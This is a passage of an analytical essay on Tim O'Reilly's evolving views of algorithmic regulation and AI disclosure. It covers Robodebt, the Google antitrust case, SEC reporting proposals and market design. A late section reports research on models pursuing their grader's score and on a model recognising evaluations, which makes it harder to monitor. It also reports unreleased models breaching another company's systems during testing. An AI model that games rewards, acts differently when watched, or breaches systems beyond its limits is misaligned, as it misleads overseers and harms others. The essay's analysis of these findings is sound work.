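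His larger example was the stock market. Economists had argued in the 1970s that companies should serve their shareholders, and boards then began paying executives largely in shares to make them do so. In *Our Skynet Moment*, O'Reilly called the pursuit of a higher share price the "master algorithm" of the economy. He quoted the economist William Lazonick's finding that Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion, or 51% of their profits, buying back their own shares between 2004 and 2013. Dividends took another 35%, which left 14% to reinvest.

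O'Reilly blamed this for much of the fall in wages from nearly 54% of US national output in 1970 to 44% in 2013. That the two trends coincided is weak evidence that one caused the other. Laura Tyson, a former White House economic adviser, warned him not to overstate the role of financial markets, because small businesses provide most jobs. He answered that the ideal of maximising profit had spread from the markets to the whole of society, a much harder claim to check. The term also describes the market only loosely, since nobody built the market to maximise anything.

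The argument gives regulators a task that the 2013 chapter never mentions. According to *WTF?*, they should work out what a company's algorithms actually optimize for and compare it with the result the law is meant to achieve. They can't do that without access to information inside the company. O'Reilly complained that Uber, Lyft and Airbnb guarded their data, even though it would settle disputes such as whether lower fares had cut drivers' incomes.

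### Appealing against software

Strether noticed that O'Reilly's chapter asks for open data but not for open source code, which anyone can read. This was an odd omission for a publisher of books on open source programming. All software has bugs, Strether argued, so a system that issues penalties automatically will sometimes penalise innocent people, and they cannot point to the bug if the program is secret. His example was the Tjosaas family. Contractors for the bank Wells Fargo twice emptied the family's house because the bank's computers had supplied the wrong address. The question of how to appeal also applies to O'Reilly's automatic speeding tickets, although the Wells Fargo case was a private company's mistake and did not involve regulation.

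Australia's welfare debt scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was a much larger test. From 2015 to 2019 the government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The amount a person could claim depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the software divided their annual income from tax records by 26 and compared that average with the earnings they had reported.

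Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The average over the year was A$500 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The student had to prove otherwise with old payslips or bank statements. If they could not, the government demanded the money back.

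The government conceded in court in November 2019 that such a debt was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Measurement failed first, because a yearly average does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The review step then failed too, even though the information it needed was arriving. People could appeal, and some won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. Officials neither contested these rulings nor changed the method, so each ruling cleared one person while the software kept sending demands to others.

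O'Reilly could fairly say that this was not algorithmic regulation, because the formula never adjusted to anything and he had told agencies to automate an action only once they knew it was effective. But in his chapter he doesn't propose giving anyone the power to stop an agency that ignores this advice. Strether's remedy would not have helped much either, because the averaging formula fits in a sentence and critics understood it without seeing any code. Claimants needed a way to make one successful appeal count for everyone in the same position. Morozov's question applies here too, because the Italian income meter he had criticised also compared two sets of records and left people to explain the difference.

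O'Reilly came to take appeals more seriously. In February 2014, somebody on Twitter accused him of caring about outcomes and not due process. He replied that this had nothing to do with anything he had written, in an exchange that McCormick preserved. In *WTF?* he wrote that he wanted to make due process faster, fairer and clearer, not throw it out. He also agreed with the law professor Tal Zarsky that it must be possible to explain why an algorithm singled somebody out, and expected such explanations to get harder as machine learning advanced.

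O'Reilly's own example was a ticket he received for running a red light. It included a time-stamped photograph of his car entering the junction after the light had changed, and he did not dispute it. That is a good standard of evidence, because the driver can see the offence. Robodebt's demands rested on an inference, which people had to disprove using records that were often years old.

### Who keeps Google honest?

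For the fourth step, O'Reilly relied partly on the threat that dissatisfied users would switch to Bing, as he wrote in his *Beyond Transparency* chapter. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* is the best evidence on whether that threat was real. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009, four years before O'Reilly's chapter, and nearly 90% in 2020, when Bing handled about 6%.

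Google's market share alone would not prove O'Reilly wrong. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry, and people may have judged the results for themselves and stayed. Evidence from Google itself is more damaging to his argument. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* highlights an internal study that found Google could make its search worse without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changed the product without worrying that users might leave.

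O'Reilly had expected competition to be effective in advertising, but Mehta found that Google had raised the price of text advertisements "without any meaningful competitive constraint", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*. Users could hardly have punished Google for this, because advertisers paid the higher prices.

Google was secure partly because most people never chose it. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to companies such as Apple to be the preset search engine on phones and browsers, and many users stick with the preset. Those searches also gave Google huge amounts of data on what users did, which it used to improve its results. The web may be open to any search engine, as O'Reilly had argued, but the data on long and short clicks that he admired belongs to Google. In 2013 he had not considered that the feedback loop that made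 Google's search engine good also made it hard to challenge.

Mehta's remedy partly opens that loop. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, as Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. He did not ban the payments, but he ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors and to supply them with search results. These terms last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

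Both sides have appealed, so the finding of monopoly could still be overturned. Google wants the whole verdict thrown out and argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the data-sharing order and argues that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on the payments without first deciding whether competition required one. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026.

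O'Reilly had lost confidence in this check well before the trial. In *What'd I miss?* he noted that the share of Google's advertising revenue coming from other companies' websites fell from nearly 30% in 2011 to about 18% in 2016, and that Amazon itself published 15 of the top 20 Kindle bestsellers. He took these as signs that the platforms were taking business from the companies that depended on them, and called for a new theory of platform regulation. O'Reilly Media's *Antitrust regulators are using the wrong tools to break up Big Tech* adds that Google competes for attention with everyone who publishes on the web, as well as with Bing. It also argues that Amazon shows featured products ahead of the ones its customers think best, so merchants have to advertise to be seen, which works as a kind of tax on them.

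He turned this into a theory in 2023 with the economists Ilan Strauss and Mariana Mazzucato, in the paper *Algorithmic Attention Rents*. In economics, a rent is income above what competition would allow, earned by controlling something scarce. On a platform, users' attention is scarce, and the ranking algorithm controls where it goes. A young platform must win users over, so it gives them the best results it can. Once they are regular users, it can put paid results above better unpaid ones. Users then get worse results, and suppliers pay for visibility they used to get free.

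O'Reilly had used Google's search ranking as his model of good regulation, but he now thought it needed to be regulated. The theory fits his old description of long and short clicks better than it might seem, because Google can measure exactly which results people find useful and still choose to show them something else first. Outsiders can't tell how often it does this by watching the results page, so the three authors wanted platforms to disclose the figures they use internally.

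## What did O'Reilly carry over to AI?

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) asked AI companies for the same kind of internal figures. He wrote it soon after the release of ChatGPT, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in advanced AI research and several governments were planning rules. He thought outsiders knew too little about how the companies controlled their systems to regulate those systems well. Without that knowledge, he wrote, regulators would "hallucinate", filling the gaps with ideas that sounded plausible but would not work.

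### Accounting standards for AI

Dozens of organisations had published principles for AI, but O'Reilly found them too vague to be much use. A company might promise to avoid unfair bias without saying what it would do if its face recognition worked less well on some skin colours. He compared this to telling companies to report their true financial condition without defining the term. US accounting standards, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), define it in great detail, and he wanted an equivalent for AI.

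His proposal starts from what AI companies already do. They collect data on how people use their products, try to provoke bad answers in tests, train models on human ratings to discourage such answers, and filter the output. Regulators would first require the companies to disclose these measurements and controls in detail. The companies would then agree on a common set of operating metrics, which are the measurements they use to run and improve their products, and report them regularly to regulators and the public. As the best practices became clear, regulators would make them compulsory.

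O'Reilly modeled his proposed institutions for AI on those of finance. An independent body would write the reporting standards, an agency like the SEC would enforce them, and auditors would check the reports. He also took up a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Heather Frase for a public ledger of incidents involving language models. He wanted companies to share information continuously, as anti-spam systems do. Unlike most financial reporting requirements, the AI reporting requirements would probably have to cover companies much smaller than those on the stock market.

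O'Reilly started from the companies' own metrics because of how accounting developed. Medieval merchants devised their bookkeeping to manage their own trading ventures, and governments made standard accounts compulsory only much later. Another argument for his choice is that managers who falsify a figure they rely on mislead themselves as well as the regulator. But accounting standards govern how a company reports a loss without limiting how much it may lose. An AI company could report faithfully that it was tuning its chatbot to keep people talking, and somebody would still have to decide whether to allow that.

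O'Reilly made an exception for decisions that are very hard to undo, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, calls "one way" doors. He was especially worried about small language models that run on a laptop, because nobody can recall them once copies have spread. He accepted that regulation might have to run ahead of industry practice in such cases, but he gave no test for identifying them. A regulator would also have to foresee an irreversible harm to act before it happened, and in the same essay O'Reilly doubted that people could usually foresee the social harms of a new technology. He asked whether a pause in 1908 would have helped anyone anticipate what the assembly line would do to the world.

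### From reports to protocols

Early in 2024 O'Reilly and Strauss founded the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. It set out to learn how companies managed their AI products and to turn the best practices into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". It concentrated on commercial risks, such as a company rushing out a product to win market share or spending too little to address a danger it had found. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy* (2026), O'Reilly compared regulators who look only at the safety of models to inspectors who check cars at the factory and ignore them on the road.

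The project did not produce the common standard. In *One Year Later* (2025), a review of its first year, it said that it "didn't get very far initially" because it had struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. But it had noticed that companies already kept detailed logs and dashboards of their systems, which regulators and auditors could use.

The history of accounting suggests that a standard would take a long time to develop. In an essay reprinted with the review, O'Reilly explained that Congress required regular, standardised accounts in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, but left the details to accountants. They did not hand the job to a single standards board until 1973. Accountants could also measure every business in money, whereas AI companies have no common unit for the harm a chatbot does.

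By March 2025 O'Reilly was describing disclosure differently, comparing it to a protocol, the set of rules by which computers exchange information (O'Reilly, 2025, *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means*). When a web browser requests a page, it sends the server its program type and the languages and formats it accepts, so the server can reply accordingly. Each side discloses what the other needs without filing a report. O'Reilly wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, to similarly disclose whom they represent, what they are permitted to do, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

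According to the subtitle of O'Reilly's 2023 essay, AI regulation should begin with "mandated disclosures", but in 2025 he wrote that people should not see disclosure as a mandate from regulators. He also wrote that the time to establish rules for disclosing operating metrics was "now", but later in the same essay that it was "too early to standardize" the reporting of them. Governments could require disclosure first and standardise it afterwards, but until they standardised it, nobody could easily make the comparisons between companies that copying GAAP was meant to allow.

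Protocols also reveal less than O'Reilly wanted to know. A browser has to state which formats it accepts, or the page may not display properly. A company gets no similar benefit from revealing that it has tuned its chatbot to be more persuasive, and no exchange between agents would require it to. Protocols are better suited to addressing the lock-in that *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes, in which technology giants keep their users by hoarding the data that makes an AI service useful to them. An open protocol could let people take that data to a competitor.

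The new approach also changed O'Reilly's view of models that anyone can download. In 2023 he gave the spread of small models as his example of a danger that might be irreversible. In the 2025 essay he welcomed downloadable models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, because they made it less likely that a few companies would control the market. Both points could be right, but he did not weigh one against the other.

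### Reporting AI incidents to investors

In October 2025 the project returned to compulsory reporting when Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposed, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, adding AI to the reports that American listed companies already file. O'Reilly and Strauss had worked on such filings before they turned to AI. Their 2021 study with Mazzucato and another colleague, listed on SSRC's *Working Papers* page, examined how the rules for annual reports helped big technology companies conceal their market power.

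They modelled the scheme on a 2023 SEC rule about cyberattacks. When AI caused a serious incident, a company would announce it within four business days on Form 8-K, which American companies use for urgent news. Examples include a model that mispriced loans, an outage, or the sudden loss of another firm's model that a product depended on. Once a year, on Form 10-K, the company would also explain how it used AI, who oversaw it, how it tested its systems, and which outside suppliers it relied on. Machine-readable labels would let outsiders compare companies, as O'Reilly had wanted in 2013.

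The test of seriousness is materiality, the standard that already governs these filings. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest. A company would have to report a change to an AI model, or a failure of one, only if it had a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results.

This is narrower than the incident ledger of 2023. A chatbot could seriously harm a few hundred people without much affecting the value of a very large company. Lawsuits can turn such a harm into a risk for investors, and Strauss and colleagues cite one alleging that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide. But investors would then learn of the harm because it had become expensive, possibly years after it happened.

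To show that companies disclosed too little, the researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. Of the 7,440 with enough text to classify, a language model rated 67% positive in tone and 18% negative. Companies rarely mentioned safety. The positive tone is weak evidence of concealment, since companies were signing many AI deals in those years and had good news to report.

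*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in Britain. Companies mentioned AI as a risk in 2.8% of reports in 2020 and 41.2% in 2025, but they wrote anything substantive about it in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports. They disclosed harm in only seven of all the reports studied. The specific questions that Strauss and colleagues proposed might draw better answers, but the British figures show that a company can easily mention a risk without revealing anything substantive about it.

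The scheme also missed the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the paper appeared, so a bank that used one of their chatbots would have had to report on it, but they would not. The 2012 JOBS Act had raised the threshold for reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, and a fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues wanted to count the investors behind such funds and to make companies register once they had raised a set amount privately, perhaps $1 billion.

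### The turn to market design

In March 2026 O'Reilly wrote in *Missing Mechanisms* that he had hoped to get operating metrics into AI regulation while governments still wanted it, but that the opportunity had been "very short". He called this failure productive because it led the project to other ways of influencing the industry. He turned to mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

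O'Reilly took YouTube as a model. Music publishers had demanded that it remove videos that used their songs without permission, and YouTube offered them a way to make money from the videos instead. He wanted similar arrangements for people whose expertise AI systems draw on. He also wanted a search service that would lead agents to the best supplier rather than the most profitable one, and some assurance that ChatGPT isn't showing a user Booking.com instead of Airbnb for commercial reasons. He made clear that his own company has a stake in this, because it is working out how to sell packaged instructions, or "skills", to agents.

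The AI Disclosures Project now builds prototypes. According to its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy*, the project has launched an initiative on open formats that would let people move an AI system's memory between services, and is still working on a marketplace for skills. In his latest statement, the lecture *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, published on 20 November 2026, O'Reilly again argued for openness, portability and interoperability.

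This work resembles his 2010 essay on government as a platform more than his 2023 essay on disclosure. Mechanism design starts from a chosen outcome, as algorithmic regulation did, but O'Reilly says the project does not aim to pick winners, and he wants the market to discover what works. He once wanted government to provide the marketplace, but now companies and volunteers would build it through shared protocols.

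### Who regulates whom

Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, distinguish regulation by algorithms from the regulation of algorithms. O'Reilly proposed the first in 2013, when he wanted governments to use algorithms to regulate drivers, banks and landlords, and the second in 2023, when he wanted governments to regulate the companies that build algorithms.

| | 2013 chapter | 2023 essay | 2025–26 work |
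|---|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated? | Anyone subject to a government's rules | AI companies, including small ones | Listed companies that make or use AI; later, buyers and sellers in AI markets |
| Who defines the outcome? | Lawmakers | Mostly the companies, through the metrics they choose | Investors, through materiality; later, the designers of protocols and markets |
| What do they measure? | Results in the world, in real time | The companies' own operating metrics | Incidents that matter to investors; later, signals exchanged through protocols |
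| Who adjusts? | The agency changes its rules | Companies retrain their systems, and standards follow best practice | Companies, under pressure from investors and competitors |
| Who audits? | Human raters, and outsiders with open data | Independent auditors, perhaps with a testing laboratory | The SEC, investors and analysts; later, anyone who can inspect the protocol |

Ulbricht and Yeung divide regulation into setting a standard, gathering information, and intervening when behaviour departs from the standard. In 2013 O'Reilly assigned all three tasks to government. The 2023 essay discusses gathering information at length but includes very little about what a regulator should do when the figures are bad.

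AI companies now run the feedback loop themselves. They decide how a model should behave, test it, retrain it when the results disappoint, and revise the tests. O'Reilly described this approvingly in 2023, writing that if results fall short of expectations, the models' "training is quickly improved". He still trusted measurement, open data and the methods of technology companies, but he dropped the public goal that the measurements were supposed to serve. He did ask whose values AI systems should follow, a question close to Morozov's, and answered that the public should at least be able to see which goals the companies had chosen.

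### What the companies' metrics can miss

The 2023 essay includes an objection to its starting point. O'Reilly reported the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's view that harms to society as a whole require a longer view and broader measurements than companies usually attempt. Facebook's counts of likes and comments were too narrow in this way.

O'Reilly's best reply is that regular reports can show when a company changes its aims. In his March 2025 essay, he pointed out that AI companies treated a model's persuasiveness as a risk to reduce, but that a company that relied on advertising would probably want to increase it. Regular reports would reveal this change as long as the company kept measuring persuasiveness the same way. They would not help with harms that no company has thought to measure.

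AI systems add a difficulty that accountants don't face, because training can teach a system to satisfy the measure. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model may learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) presents a test for this. A model that starts using a certain style of computer code after learning that its grader prefers that style may be pursuing the score, or it may have inferred that users like the style too.

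To separate these explanations, the researchers trained models on invented documents that taught them the grader favored one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference the models followed. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in finished products, which do receive safety training.

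Tests have become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good results weaker evidence about ordinary use, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because of the test. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so evaluators can learn less by reading it.

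These findings undermine O'Reilly's 2023 claim that AI systems "do what they are told" and that people mainly need to know what companies are telling them, though he did add "for now, at least". A model that pursues its score does what its training rewarded, which may differ from any instruction its developers wrote. A regulator would need to know what the company intended, how the grader scored answers, and how the system behaved in real use. In the SEC's account of the Balboa case, someone invented the false prices, but an AI company could report its test results honestly and still give a false picture if its system behaved better in the tests than with customers.

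O'Reilly's language about AI risk has changed. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, wrote that market competition, "not rogue models", created the risks that companies needed to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it had not yet released had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. That October, O'Reilly (2026) cited the breach in *Human-Pilled*, called agents left to themselves "runaway magic", and compared them to the enchanted brooms in *Fantasia*, a comparison he had once made for Facebook's news feed. He used the comparison to argue that agents need human expertise to guide them. The breach also strengthens the case for the incident ledger he had proposed in 2023, because a ledger records what a system did to somebody else. The narrower 2025 scheme would not have required a private company to report such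 a breach.

### How the plan compares with current rules

Current rules contain several of the same parts in a different order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These requirements resemble O'Reilly's first step and his ledger, but the law concentrates on catastrophic risks and lets each company write its own framework, so outsiders cannot compare frameworks as they compare accounts. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, whereas O'Reilly's auditors would have had a standard to check against.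 Britain is following his order more closely. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to work with companies on voluntary good practice that could later inform formal standards. The proposal closest to his operating metrics comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

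These similarities don't show that O'Reilly influenced the rules, since the same model had been available to everyone in financial regulation for decades. Some of the clearest attention to his AI work has come from people interested in markets. *Tim O'Reilly on market design in the age of A.I* (2026), a post on a market design blog, quotes his 2026 essay at length. The SSRC also lists a World Economic Forum policy site among the outlets that picked up an article he co-wrote on open protocols.
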